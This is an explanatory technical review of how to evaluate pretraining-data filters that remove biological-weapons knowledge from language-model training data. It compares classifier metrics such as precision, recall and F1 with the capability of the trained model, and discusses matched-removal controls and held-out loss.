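# Judging Hazard Filters for Training Data: Classifier Accuracy or the Capability of the Trained Model

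## How a hazard filter works and where its quality can be measured

A hazard filter removes text that contains dangerous knowledge, such as information about biological or chemical weapons, from the data used to train a language model. It scores each piece of text with a classifier or a simpler rule, such as a list of suspect words, and removes text that scores above a threshold. Researchers judge a filter by comparing its decisions with the labels on a sample of documents, or by training a model on the filtered data and testing what the model can still do.

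### Why developers filter before training

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first stage of its training. The model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the true next token more likely. This process repeats across the whole collection of text. Pretraining a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text, "curated and filtered for quality and safety".

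Later stages of training teach the model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. But the knowledge behind a refused answer stays in the weights, and users keep finding prompts that get past the refusal. Unlearning methods try to remove knowledge from a finished model. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI company Anthropic, filters the training data instead, because unlearning can leave some of the harmful content in place or damage other abilities.

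The case for filtering is strongest for open-weight models, because anyone can download them and train them further, and the developer cannot recall them after release. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that earlier safeguards failed within several hundred steps of fine-tuning (further training on a small, chosen set of text), while its filtered models withstood 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (AI Security Institute, 2026) notes that some developers have used filtering to justify releasing weights at all.

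How long the protection lasts varies. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) filtered viral proteins out of the training data for models that read protein sequences instead of human language. About $80 of computing time restored the lost performance, even in the largest model. A filter also doesn't affect text that a user supplies later. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well on questions about biological threats when the prompt included a passage containing the answer.

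### From a definition to a tested model

Building and testing a hazard filter involves defining the hazard, labelling examples, training a classifier, setting a threshold, removing text, training a model and testing the model, in that order. O'Brien and colleagues, who work mainly at the research group EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, carried out every step in public.

They defined the hazard as knowledge closely related to biological weapons, in areas such as dual-use virology and viral engineering. They counted everything else as text to keep, including papers on offensive cybersecurity, which a filter with a wider definition would have removed. Definitions differ widely between developers, and the word "safety" in a model's documentation does not show which definition was used. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for personal data and sexual content,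 and leaves detection tailored to individual harms to future work. Bengio and colleagues point out that even with a definition, whether a text is harmful depends on its context.

O'Brien and colleagues started their set of labelled examples with 24,453 scientific papers that biosecurity specialists had selected as closely related to the hazard and 66,360 papers on general biology. Scientific papers differ greatly from the web pages that make up most training data, so the team also had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles, and had a larger model label about 75,000 web documents.

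They drew up a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms from the hazardous papers. More than nine in ten documents contain fewer than two of these terms and pass immediately. The version of the filter that takes the least compute removes all the others. The more selective version sends them to a classifier, a small language model trained on the labelled examples to return a score between 0 and 1. The threshold on that score matters as much as the classifier. A threshold of 0.0105 removed about 5 percent of the documents in the last phase of training, while a threshold of 0.5 throughout training removed about 2 percent.

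The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the individual weights) from scratch. They trained one, the baseline, on the unfiltered data and the others on filtered versions, topped up so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens. They then ran the same tests on all the models.

A filter can score individual tokens instead of whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) did this and either hid the flagged tokens from the model or stopped the model from learning to predict them. They filtered medical text as a stand-in for a real hazard because the models they could train were too small to show dangerous abilities.

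### Scores of the filter's decisions

Once the threshold is set, and before any language model is trained, the filter can be tested on labelled documents that were not used to build it. Scoring its decisions against the labels gives a document-level metric, a term that also covers scores on labelled tokens. The table shows how O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist performed on roughly 30,300 documents. The counts are calculated from their published precision and recall and rounded to the nearest hundred.

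| | Filter removes | Filter keeps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled hazardous | 10,600 | 200 | 10,800 |
| Labelled as other text | 13,500 | 6,000 | 19,500 |
| Total | 24,100 | 6,200 | 30,300 |

Precision is the share of removed items that are hazardous, which here is 10,600 out of 24,100, or 44 percent. Recall is the share of hazardous items that the filter removes, which here is 10,600 out of 10,800, or 98 percent. This blocklist misses only 200 hazardous items, but it also removes 13,500 items of ordinary biology.

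F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here comes to 0.61. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two, so a filter cannot get a high F1 by removing everything. F1 also weights precision and recall equally, which may not suit a developer who considers missing one weapons document worse than losing a hundred textbooks.

All three numbers are measured at a single threshold. A lower threshold removes more text, so recall rises or stays the same, and precision usually falls. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a chosen threshold. It is the probability that the classifier scores a random hazardous item above a random harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means a perfect ranking. A classifier with an excellent AUROC can still make a poor filter if the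 developer sets the threshold too high or too low.

### Scores of the trained model

Quality can also be measured at the end of the chain, with a model-level metric that compares a model trained on the filtered data with one trained without the filter. Such a metric always covers two areas of knowledge: the forget domain, which the filter should keep out of the model, and the retain domain, which it should leave intact. For Rathi and Radford, the forget domain was medicine and the retain domain was everything else. They watched biology most closely because it lies next to medicine and an imprecise filter would damage it first.

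One way to measure the model's capability in either domain is to test how well it predicts held-out text, which is text that was in no model's training data. The usual measure is held-out loss, the average cross-entropy of the model's predictions, and a higher loss means worse predictions. A successful filter raises the loss on the forget domain and leaves it almost unchanged on the retain domain.

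The other common way is to ask the model questions. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) released the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a public set of several thousand four-choice questions on knowledge close to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The paper treats a low score as a sign that a model probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. A high score does not prove danger, because the model may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan.

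On the biology questions, the baseline model of O'Brien and colleagues scored 52.8 percent, and the model trained on data filtered with the blocklist scored 39.9 percent. Guessing would score 25 percent. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) lists four open models that scored between 78 and 86 percent on the same questions, so a score of 40 could just as easily come from a small model or a short training run as from a good filter. Only a comparison with a baseline of the same size, trained for the same length of time, can separate these causes.

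### Why the scores can come apart

Document-level metrics measure how accurately a filter classifies text, while model-level metrics measure the trained model's hazardous capability, which the filter exists to limit. The two often improve together, but they can differ because a label records a text's subject, which is an imperfect guide to how much a model learns from the text.

Rathi and Radford wanted to remove text that makes a model better at medicine. They trained their classifier to find tokens related to medical knowledge, an objective they call "really a proxy" for that goal. The classifier will flag some text that has no effect on medical ability, and it will miss some text that contributes to that ability without stating any medical facts.

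OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English documents, a few of which happened to contain a sentence or two of French, and the model picked up basic French. A filter that sorted documents by language would have correctly labelled the documents containing French as English and kept them.

Precision and recall also give every document the same weight, even though documents differ in how much they affect the trained model. One missed paper with an unusual laboratory method may add much more to a model's capability than two hundred missed papers that repeat what is in any virology textbook, which may add nothing. Harmless documents removed by mistake also differ in how much their loss matters, since the model may learn the same facts from the remaining text.

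The blocklist in the table seems to be a case of this, because its precision and recall could not have predicted how the trained model performed. When O'Brien and colleagues used it throughout training, the model's average over four tests of general knowledge and language ability fell only from 56.1 to 55.5 percent, although a precision of 44 percent suggests serious harm to the retain domain. The model also still scored well above chance on the WMDP biology questions, where the filter's recall of 98 percent might lead one to expect no knowledge of the forget domain. Some of that score reflects questions that a model can answer from the options alone.

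The difficulty remains even with better classifiers. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) consider finer methods, including token-by-token removal and direct estimates of each document's influence on the model, and conclude that even these remain "a proxy for what knowledge the final model will ultimately acquire". In at least one case, the proxy was misleading. When Chen and colleagues added the classifier with the best F1 to their filter as a second step, the trained model's hazard score rose slightly instead of falling. Rathi and Radford are more optimistic, and interpret their own training runs as evidence that their classifier's objective and the real one mostly agree at scale.

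The main reason to use anything other than model-level metrics is that they are expensive. A single training run took O'Brien and colleagues about 15,600 GPU hours, or five days on 128 high-end chips, and the compute contract for all their pretraining runs came to 476,000 dollars. Training their classifier used about 0.02 percent of the computation of one such run. A developer can therefore test hundreds of classifiers and thresholds on labelled documents for less than it costs to train a model and measure the effect of one filter.

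Researchers set filter thresholds in different ways. Rathi and Radford used the threshold with the highest F1, except in experiments that varied the threshold. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately filtered too much in order to miss as little hazardous material as possible. Chen and colleagues trained models at several thresholds and highlighted one at which the hazard score fell but scores on tests of harmless abilities did not drop significantly. These choices reflect different views of which score a developer should use to tune a hazard filter.

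## Scoring the filter on labelled documents

A filter's score on a document-level metric depends as much on the labelled test documents as on the filter. O'Brien and colleagues published enough detail about their biology filter to show how large the test set's effect can be.

### Where the labels come from

Expert labels are the hardest to get. O'Brien and colleagues took theirs from two collections of papers that Li and colleagues had assembled alongside WMDP. The hazardous collection includes the papers used to write the benchmark's questions. The other covers general biology and excludes papers that matched keywords for the hazardous topics. Excluding those papers makes the two groups easier to tell apart, but it removes many of the borderline papers on which a filter is most likely to fail.

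A strong language model can label much more text than experts can. O'Brien and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to label their web documents. They instructed it to label borderline documents as hazardous and to lean towards that label for technical text about COVID-19. Rathi and Radford had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 label whole documents as medical or not. To label individual tokens, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic. They selected 600 medical features and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with weaker activations, to cover all of a phrase like "insert the catheter" and not just the last word.

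Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the harmless ones by answering harmless chemistry and biology exam questions, and a version of it trained only to be helpful wrote the harmful ones by answering WMDP questions. The best classifier reached an F1 of 0.96 on these documents, and another that needed little enough compute to run on all the training data reached 0.94. These scores measure how well a classifier separates two sets of model-written answers. Chen and colleagues suspect that real training documents differ from these answers, which may be why the classifier with the higher score did not improve their filter.

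### From examples to decisions

Developers usually divide labelled documents into a training set for building the filter, a validation set for choosing its settings and a test set for the final score. O'Brien and colleagues used 198,184 documents for training, 30,337 for validation and 30,330 for testing. They kept each paper in the same set as the lectures, exams and articles rewritten from it, so that the classifier could not learn the content of a test paper from one of its rewrites.

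To build the blocklist, Llama extracted technical terms from the 15,231 hazardous papers in the training set, and a second pass kept the terms relevant to biological risk. The team then used the validation set to decide how specific a term had to be. They kept terms for which hazardous papers made up at least 40 percent of the occurrences, which left 6,178. (The paper's main text gives the source as all 24,453 hazardous papers. If that were correct, some terms would come from the test papers themselves, and the measured recall would be too high.)

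Some terms on the blocklist are narrow, such as "filoviruses", the family that includes Ebola. Others, such as "bioinformatics" and "vertebrate cells", are common in harmless research, which helps explain why the blocklist flags so much ordinary biology.

In the two-stage version of the filter, flagged documents go to a classifier built on ModernBERT-Large, a small language model designed for tasks like this. In an example from O'Brien and colleagues, two sentences mention pathogens, but the classifier should remove only the one that begins a list of steps for creating a pathogen and keep the one that advises readers to cover their coughs. The classifier reads at most 8,192 tokens at a time, so it scores a longer document in pieces. The filter removes the whole document if any piece scores above the threshold, so long documents have more chances to be removed.

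The threshold determines which documents the team removes. At the main setting of 0.0105, the team removes a document with a score of 0.02, which would count as harmless under the usual cutoff of 0.5. Some classifiers assign grades instead of a score between 0 and 1. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) used a classifier that grades documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful), and treated grades of 3 and above as harmful. Those grades covered 5.5 percent of the 500 billion training tokens.

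### Why precision fell from 58 to 44 percent

O'Brien and colleagues published precision and recall for the blocklist but not for the classifier. They scored the blocklist with and without the web documents that Llama had labelled. Including those documents lowered precision from 58.28 to 44.02 percent, while recall stayed at about 98 percent.

The counts behind these percentages explain the fall. Without the web documents, the test set holds 9,782 hazardous documents and 12,884 others. The blocklist's recall of 98.02 percent means it flagged 9,588 of the hazardous ones. Those make up 58.28 percent of everything it flagged, so it flagged about 16,452 documents in total, of which 6,864 are harmless. The same calculation for the full test set of 10,809 hazardous documents and 19,521 others gives the last column of the table, to within one document.

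| | Without web documents | Web documents added | Full test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous, flagged | 9,588 | 1,027 | 10,615 |
| Hazardous, passed | 194 | 0 | 194 |
| Other, flagged | 6,864 | 6,637 | 13,501 |
| Other, passed | 6,020 | 0 | 6,020 |
| Precision | 58.3% | 13.4% | 44.0% |
| Recall | 98.0% | 100% | 98.2% |

The team drew the added web documents from text that the blocklist had already flagged, so it necessarily flagged all of them. The blocklist's decisions on the other documents stayed the same, so the whole fall in precision comes from the change in the test set.

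The recall of 98 percent doesn't show how many hazardous web pages the blocklist misses, because the test set contains no such pages. A page that explains a dangerous technique in everyday words might use none of the 6,178 terms. The rewritten papers, which make up 7,338 of the 10,809 hazardous documents, don't test this, because the instructions for writing the lectures and articles required the model to keep all technical terminology. A blocklist that flags a paper will therefore usually flag its rewrites too. O'Brien and colleagues say the result suggests that their filter removes the vast majority of hazardous documents. The test supports this for scientific papers, but not for the web pages that make up most of the training data.

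### Precision at the prevalence of real text

Prevalence, the share of documents that are hazardous, is 36 percent in the full test set. It must be far lower in ordinary web text, though nobody has measured it well. Other narrow subjects give a rough idea of how low. In the web text used by *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026), astronomy made up 0.53 percent, the programming language Rust 0.22 percent and Chinese 0.15 percent.

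Suppose that 0.1 percent of documents are hazardous, or 1,000 in every million. The blocklist removed 8.42 percent of the documents in the main phase of training, which is 84,200 in every million. Even if all 1,000 hazardous documents were among them, precision would be 1,000 / 84,200, or about 1.2 percent. In general,

precision = recall × prevalence / share of documents removed.

As long as the filter removes the same share of the data, better recall cannot raise precision above this ceiling. At the recall measured on the test set, the blocklist's F1 would be 0.02 instead of 0.61.

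The assumed prevalence may be too low. Llama labelled about 11 percent of the roughly 75,000 flagged web documents as hazardous. If these documents are typical of what the blocklist flags, precision on web text is about 11 percent and prevalence is at least 0.9 percent. The true figures could be lower, because Llama's instructions favoured the hazardous label. On either estimate, precision in the training data is far below the 44 percent measured on the test set.

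Both figures can be right, because precision depends on the documents being scored as well as on the filter. It varies with the share of hazardous documents and with the kind of harmless text. The blocklist flagged 69 percent of the harmless documents in the test set, many of which are biology papers, but less than 9 percent of all documents in the main training data. Two filters can therefore be ranked by precision only if both are scored on the same documents, and the ranking may still change on a different mixture.

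Low precision can also make a filter seem more harmful than it is. At a prevalence of 0.1 percent, the blocklist removes more than 80 harmless documents for every hazardous one, yet about 92 percent of the harmless text remains. Models trained on such data lost little general ability, and O'Brien and colleagues came to think that filters more often remove too little than too much. The false positive rate, the share of harmless documents removed, is a better measure of the harm a filter does because it does not depend on how rare hazardous documents are.

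The share of hazardous material left after filtering can depend on how common that material is, even though recall does not. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* gives a formula for a filter that removes chess games containing a check and replaces them with other games from the same source. About 94 percent of games contain a check, so most of the replacements do too. A filter with 98 percent recall would leave moves made in check at 26 percent of their original density. For a subject found in 0.1 percent of documents, the same reasoning gives almost exactly 2 percent, so replacing the removed documents adds back little hazardous material when the hazard is rare.

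### What a correct label leaves out

A yes-or-no label doesn't record how much a document teaches. The instructions told Llama to flag any document that matched at least one of several kinds of hazardous content, so a document that touches on one of them gets the same label as a detailed treatment of all of them.

A single label also doesn't show where in a document the hazard is. If a long document is labelled "harmless" but contains one dangerous passage, a filter that keeps it is scored as correct. The classifier in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* read only the first 512 tokens of each document. The researchers could not reduce the astronomy tokens to less than a tenth of their original number by changing its threshold, and had to use the labels themselves to remove more. Some of the remaining astronomy was probably in documents that open with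 another subject.

Token labels deal with this problem directly, but scores on tokens and documents are not comparable. Rathi and Radford's final token classifier reached an F1 of 0.894 on test tokens, and their document classifier reached 0.941 on test documents. Finding the exact tokens is harder than sorting whole documents, so the token classifier's lower score does not mean that it makes a worse filter.

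### Errors in the labels

A filter's score against imperfect labels measures its agreement with whoever or whatever produced the labels. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their token labels contain systematic errors, and they did not expect a good classifier to match them perfectly. A filter trained on such labels can also learn their errors. When Rathi and Radford trained a larger document classifier on labels from a weak one, it did worse than the weak one, though token classifiers trained the same way did better than the weak classifier that supplied their labels.

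Small labelling error rates matter most when the hazard is rare. Suppose a labeller is right 99 percent of the time, and 1,000 documents in a million are hazardous. The labeller correctly marks 990 of these as hazardous but also marks 9,990 harmless ones. A perfect filter, which removes exactly the 1,000 hazardous documents, would have a measured recall of 9 percent, because most of the documents labelled hazardous are harmless and the filter correctly keeps them.

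Finding a filter's misses in real training data is also slow. If 0.1 percent of documents were hazardous and the blocklist's true recall were 98 percent, only about one in 46,000 of the documents it passed would be hazardous. O'Brien and colleagues did not score their filters on the training data, because labelling enough of it would have been too difficult.

### What the score is good for

Scoring a filter on labelled documents takes few resources and is repeatable. The labels stay fixed, so developers can change one part of a filter at a time and see the effect. Rathi and Radford did this with several classifiers, and raised F1 on their test tokens from 0.812 with ModernBERT-Large to 0.894 with their own model.

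The choice of test documents still matters. In one of their steps, training the underlying model on more medical papers raised F1 on the validation set from 0.830 to 0.834, but F1 on the test set fell from 0.880 to 0.877. About three quarters of the validation documents were academic papers, while all the test documents were web pages. Such small differences in F1 may be chance, but a developer who plans to filter web pages has more reason to trust the test set result.

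Scoring individual documents also shows which texts a filter got wrong. O'Brien and colleagues read samples of what their two-stage filter had removed. They found a news report on oil prices during the pandemic, a Wikipedia article about a basketball tournament cut short by COVID-19, and a programmer's question about making software harder to reverse-engineer. The filter had also removed translation exercises, possibly because the classifier was trained only on English. Each mistake suggests a type of harmless text to add to the classifier's training set. Missed documents are just as useful. The blocklist passed only 194 of the hazardous documents in the test set, few enough for a developer to read them all and look for terms to add.

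## Paired training runs and matched-removal controls

The conclusions researchers can draw from comparing a filtered model with its baseline depend on what replaces the removed text and on whether they also test the effect of removing harmless text.

### The basic experiment

The researchers train two models from scratch, one on a collection of text and the other on a filtered copy. They keep everything else the same, including the architecture, the number of tokens and the schedule for how strongly the training algorithm adjusts the weights. They then run the same forget-domain and retain-domain tests on both models and attribute any differences in score to the filter.

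In O'Brien and colleagues' runs, the size of the adjustments rose briefly and then shrank by a factor of 25 over 119,209 steps. A final phase, known as annealing, added 11,921 steps on a mixture richer in scientific papers and instructions. A filtered run that ran out of data early would miss the end of this schedule. The model would then probably do worse on every test, including the hazard questions, making the filter look more effective than it was.

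The baseline model also needs a capability that filtering could remove. If it scores near chance, a perfect filter and a useless one give the same result. O'Brien and colleagues trained their baseline until it scored above 50 percent on the WMDP biology questions, and added extra scientific text to the annealing mixture to help it reach that score. Rathi and Radford found in early experiments that even their largest models did poorly on medical tests after training on ordinary web text, so they switched to educational web pages.

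### What fills the gap

O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist removed 8.42 percent of the documents in the main phase of training. If those documents were of average length, they contained about 42 billion of the 500 billion tokens. The true number is probably higher, because a long document is more likely to contain two of the listed terms. Researchers who want both models to train on the same number of tokens have to make up for the removed ones, and each way of doing so leaves a different mismatch between the two training runs.

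| How the gap is filled | What matches the baseline | What still differs |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | No added or repeated text | Fewer tokens and a shorter schedule |
| Repeating the remaining text | Number of tokens and schedule | Less distinct text |
| New text from a larger pool | Number of tokens, schedule and amount of distinct text | New documents, and a smaller share from the filtered field |
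| Harmless text from the filtered field | Number of tokens, schedule and roughly the share from that field | Any hazardous text that the classifier wrongly approved |

Chen and colleagues started with more documents than they needed, so that the filtered dataset had as many examples as the unfiltered one. Neither model has to train on repeated text, but the developer needs spare data. The documents that replace the removed ones also come from the general mixture, so if the filter removes a lot of ordinary chemistry and biology, the model trains on less science overall.

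O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models for slightly more than one pass through the data, which repeated some text. They also replaced removed documents with others that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had approved. They did this to keep the share of scientific text about the same, so that a fall in the hazard score would be less likely to come from a general shortage of science. But hazardous documents that the classifier missed can return to the training data this way.

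Two models trained on the same number of tokens may have seen different amounts of distinct text, because one may have repeated more of its data. *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026) compared small models trained on two collections, BabyLM and Britannica. The BabyLM models had trained for more steps, so they were retrained with the same number of steps as the Britannica models. The retrained models still led by 5.5 to 7.5 points on a grammar test, which ruled out longer training as the explanation. The control could not rule out another explanation, that the BabyLM collection contained more distinct text. Similarly, if a filtered model repeats some of its data to match the unfiltered model's token count, a lower score could come from seeing less distinct text rather than from the loss of hazardous content.

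The text that replaces the removed data can change a filter's apparent side effects. Glarou and Jaggi removed the most strongly medical documents, which made up 20 percent of all tokens, and trained for the same number of steps as the baseline. At all four model sizes, the filtered model's loss on general text was 0.02 to 0.03 lower than the baseline's, so the filter seemed to improve general ability. This is probably because the remaining text replaced the medical documents, so the model read 25 percent more of it.

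Glarou and Jaggi also tested a filter that hides individual medical tokens. Hidden tokens keep their place in the document and nothing replaces them, so the model has fewer tokens to learn from. With this filter, general loss rose by 0.02 to 0.06. Gaps in the middle of sentences may account for some of the rise. But part of the difference between the two filters probably arises because only the other filter's removed text was replaced, and ignoring this would make the comparison unfair to the token filter.

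O'Brien and colleagues report a similarly puzzling result on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. The baseline scored 47.1 percent. The two models whose annealing data went through both the blocklist and the classifier scored 54.1 and 51.8, while the two whose annealing data went through only the blocklist scored 47.3 and 48.9. Removing text about viruses is unlikely to make a model better at this task. The pattern would fit an effect of the replacement documents, but with one run of each kind it could also be chance.

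### Removing the same amount of something else

Even when the gap left by the filtered text is filled well, the hazard score may fall because the model lacks the hazardous knowledge, knows less biology in general, or was harmed by repeated text. A matched-removal control helps separate these causes. In this extra training run, the researchers leave the hazardous text in, remove the same amount of other text, and fill the gap in the same way.

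The simplest matched-removal control removes text at random. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, used it to study whether a model that had learned facts in English could recall them in Persian. They took 500 facts and deleted every sentence about their subjects from the Persian training text, so that the model could not learn the facts there. This also made the collection smaller, so for the control they deleted a comparable amount of Persian text at random but kept every sentence that mentioned the subject or object of any of the facts.

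A control for a hazard filter needs to exempt hazardous documents from random removal. Otherwise, randomly removing 8 percent of documents removes about 8 percent of the hazardous ones, and the control begins to resemble a weak filter.

Random removal measures the effect of losing text in general, which in many experiments will be close to zero. If the researchers replace the removed text from a large pool, the resulting collection is another sample of the same mixture. This control reveals little about the effect of losing biology text, because it removes biology only in proportion to its small share of the data. A stricter control removes as many harmless documents from the same field as the filter removed, matched as closely as possible in length and source. For a filter aimed at dangerous virology, these might be papers on plant viruses or vaccine storage.

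In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), researchers studied how language models learn grammar. They removed sentences that seemed to help a model learn a grammatical pattern indirectly, then retrained the model with the same initial weights and data order. In a control run, they instead removed a random group of the same size, matched on features such as sentence length. For all 15 patterns and all five starting models, removing the indirect evidence reduced accuracy more than the control removal did. The difference ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with random removal for text related to biological threats.

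The grammar study also tested BM25, a formula that search engines use to rank texts by the words they share with a query. Sharing words with the test sentences did not by itself make a training sentence important. A blocklist also selects text by its words, and only a control run can show how much of the text it removes affects the hazard score.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a team trains three models and tests them on the same questions about biological threats.

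| Training data | Score | Fall from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered (baseline) | 43% | |
| Hazard filter applied | 35% | 8 points |
| Same amount of harmless biology removed | 41% | 2 points |

The paired run alone would credit the filter with eight points. The control shows that removing biology of any kind costs two, so six of the eight are specific to the hazardous text. This calculation is called a difference in differences:

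specific effect = (baseline − filtered) − (baseline − matched) = (43 − 35) − (43 − 41) = 6 points.

Both differences start from the same baseline, so the baseline cancels out and the specific effect is the matched score minus the filtered score, 41 − 35. The baseline is still needed to measure the total effect.

The full eight-point drop is a real reduction in what the model can answer. But deleting biology papers without checking them for hazards would have produced two of those points, and those two reflect the loss of knowledge that nobody wanted to remove. If the matched model had scored 36 percent, only one point would be specific to the hazardous text. The filter would then mostly reduce how much biology the model learns in general, but the paired run would still show the same eight-point drop.

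The subtraction is accurate only if the control documents closely match the hazardous ones. If the hazardous documents are dense research papers and the control documents are short news items, the control will understate the effect of losing ordinary science. Scores also vary by chance between runs, which matters when the difference is only two points.

Without a third run as a control, researchers can compare the drop on the forget test with the drop on a retain test. On a subset of the WMDP biology questions that is harder to guess, O'Brien and colleagues' baseline scored 43.0 percent and the model trained with the blocklist throughout scored 35.4 percent, a drop of 7.6 points. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions in 57 subjects, the drop was 1.7 points. The 5.9-point difference is weaker evidence than a control run would provide, because a point on one test is not equivalent to a point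 on the other and most of MMLU has nothing to do with biology.

Chen and colleagues used a closer retain test, the chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, because they expected an overly aggressive filter to damage those subjects first. At their chosen threshold, these scores did not fall significantly, while the score on hazard questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. This makes a general loss of science knowledge a less likely explanation for the drop. However, the drop is only 2.9 points, so a general loss of one point would account for about a third of it, and the MMLU questions may not be sensitive enough to detect a loss that small.

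### Comparing rival filters and matching the format

When researchers compare two filters, each should remove the same share of the data. Otherwise one may look better at suppressing a hazard just because it removes more. In the annealing phase, O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist removed 9.36 percent of documents and their two-stage filter removed 4.96 percent, so a difference in results could come from how much each filter removed as well as from which documents it chose. One way to fix this would be to require more blocklisted terms per document until the blocklist also removed 4.96 percent.

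Rathi and Radford controlled for the amount of data removed. They set the thresholds of their token and document filters to remove chosen shares of all tokens, from 3 to 50 percent, and trained a model at each setting so they could compare the filters across the whole range. When the two filters reduced medical ability equally, the token filter reduced biology ability less.

The share of data removed should be measured in tokens, because documents vary widely in length. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), which compares ways of selecting useful training text, kept a fixed percentage of tokens for this reason.

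Another control is for the format of the text. Suppose all the virology in a collection comes from journal articles and everything else comes from web pages. A model trained without the virology has never seen a reference list or a figure caption, so it will predict virology papers badly even if it has learned the facts elsewhere. Researchers may mistake the poor predictions for missing knowledge.

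In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added general scientific papers to the text that every model trained on. They processed these papers the same way as the virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics papers that the filtered models were not trained on, so all the models learned what a processed paper looks like. The general papers match the cybersecurity papers best, because both came from the same archive. The virology papers came from a different archive, so some differences in style may remain.

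### Which studies ran these controls

Most of the prominent studies of hazard filtering do not report a matched-removal control among their main results. Chen and colleagues, O'Brien and colleagues, Rathi and Radford, Maiwald and colleagues, and Glarou and Jaggi all compared filtered models with an unfiltered baseline, but their main results include no run with random removal or with removal of harmless text from the same field.

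Researchers who select training data for quality use random controls much more often than those who filter out hazards. *Predictive Data Selection* (2025) includes a model trained on randomly selected documents, with the same data pool and training settings as its other models. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), a selection method beat a random control by 4.13 percentage points, and by 3.40 after the researchers removed text that overlapped with the test questions. These methods aim to do better than chance selection, so a random baseline is the obvious comparison. Random controls may be so rare in hazard filtering because the obvious comparison there is with no filter.

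Some of the hazard studies contain other comparisons that partly serve as controls. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models with filters of increasing width. The narrowest removed 0.11 percent of the entries and the widest removed 4.8 percent, about 42 times as many. In their 650-million-parameter model, the damage on viral proteins, measured as the increase in loss, rose only from 0.102 with the narrowest filter to 0.161 with the widest. When they removed only some viral families, the damage was largely limited to those families. Both results suggest that the content of the removed data matters much more than the amount.

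Rathi and Radford's tests with deliberately bad labels support the same conclusion. They flipped a random share of their classifier's decisions, so the filters kept some medical tokens and removed some harmless ones. This increased the total amount removed, because most tokens are harmless, but the filters became less effective against medical knowledge.

Roland and colleagues came close to a matched control in an experiment with children's stories. They chose four of 48 topics and trained four models, each of which kept one of the four topics and left out the other three. The models therefore lost similar kinds and amounts of text, but on different topics. The model that kept stories about alien encounters predicted them as well as the baseline had after 99 percent of its training. It predicted stories about deadlines, which were left out of its training, only as well as the baseline had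 after 65 percent.

For biological threats, the best evidence comes from comparing two of O'Brien and colleagues' filters. The blocklist alone removes every document it flags, while the two-stage filter keeps the flagged documents that a classifier approves. If the loss of ordinary biology caused much of the fall in the hazard score, the blocklist should have lowered the score further. On the questions that are harder to guess, the two models scored almost the same, 35.4 percent with the blocklist and 35.3 percent with the two-stage filter. This suggests that the approved documents contributed little to the score, but there was only one run of each, and the two-stage filter's threshold was low enough that it also removed harmless text.

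Those approved documents would make a good matched control because they share vocabulary with the hazardous text and the classifier has already sorted them. With one more training run, a team could remove them, keep an equal amount of hazardous text in the training data, and compare the resulting model with the existing ones.

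## Loss on held-out hazardous text

A held-out loss test compares how well a filtered model and its baseline predict hazardous text that neither saw in training. It needs no answer key or further training, and it works on models far too small to pass an exam.

### What the loss measures

At every position in a text, a language model gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The cross-entropy loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the token that actually follows. Held-out loss is the average over all N tokens of the test text:

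loss = −(1/N) × the sum of ln p(true token | preceding tokens).

If the model gives the true token a probability of 1 in 20, the loss at that position is ln 20, or 3.0. If the probability is 1 in 2, the loss is 0.7. A model that gives equal probability to each of 100,000 tokens has a loss of 11.5.

Loss changes gradually because it depends on the probability of the correct answer, while a question score depends only on which answer is most probable. Suppose training raises the probability of the correct answer from 1 to 10 percent, while a wrong answer stays at 30 percent. The model still gets the question wrong, but its loss on the correct answer has fallen from 4.6 to 2.3. Small models can stay in this range, scoring at chance, throughout training. When Rathi and Radford tried question tests on their smaller models, even the baselines scored too low to show whether filtering had any effect.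 Glarou and Jaggi used the same medical exams with small models, but measured the loss on the text of the correct answer instead of counting right answers.

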